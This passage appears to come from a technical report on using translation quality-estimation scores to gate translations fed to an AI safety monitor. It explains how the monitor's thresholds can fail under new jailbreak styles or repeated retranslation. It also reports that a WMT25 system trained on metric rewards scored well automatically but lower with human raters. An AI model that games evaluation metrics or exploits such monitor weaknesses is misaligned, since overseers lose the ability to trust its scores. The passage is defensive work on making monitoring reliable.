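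The promise can still fail when the text changes. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) confirmed that the method needs exchangeable data to work well on translation scores. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official part of a tweet dataset and tested them on another, the thresholds kept the right label only 80% of the time in Moroccan Arabic. A new chatbot, a new translator or a new style of jailbreak could make a monitor fail in the same way, so the organisation would have to collect fresh labels after such changes.

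### Retranslating until the score is high enough

Retranslating an answer until one version passes the check gives a bad translation more chances to pass. In the basic example, QE misses 40% of bad translations. If a translator gets a phrase wrong every time and QE's errors are independent across attempts, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Picking the highest-scoring of several translations has the same effect.

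WMT's organisers saw a related problem in 2025 with the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose training rewarded high scores from xCOMET and a version of GEMBA. It ranked first in the automatic evaluation for every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters often placed it lower. In Icelandic, they gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still translated well in many languages, but the automatic scores exaggerated its quality.

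Switching to another QE model for the final check may not be enough. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the scores of different trained metrics often rise and fall together. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* with translations from English into Chinese. They used COMET to choose among 20 versions of each translation. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, and the average CometKiwi score rose from 81.2 to 82.0, although CometKiwi was not used to choose. ChrF, which compares characters with a reference, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

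ChrF may undervalue good translations that use different words, so a drop in its score doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But comparisons with human ratings showed a similar distortion in COMET's scores. Pombal and colleagues developed a correction that predicts what COMET's score would have been without the selection. The correction worked best with metrics that use reference translations, which a live monitor doesn't have. With QE models alone, it ranked translation systems slightly less accurately than uncorrected COMET.

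A monitor can still choose between translations, as long as the threshold is set afterwards. Bilingual people should label the translations that remain after any selection or retranslation, because the classifier receives those. They should also check a random sample of the translations the monitor accepts. In the basic example, QE accepts 8,250 translations, of which 600 are bad, so a sample of 300 would contain about 22 bad ones. A much higher number would show that the threshold no longer works, even if the average QE score had gone up.
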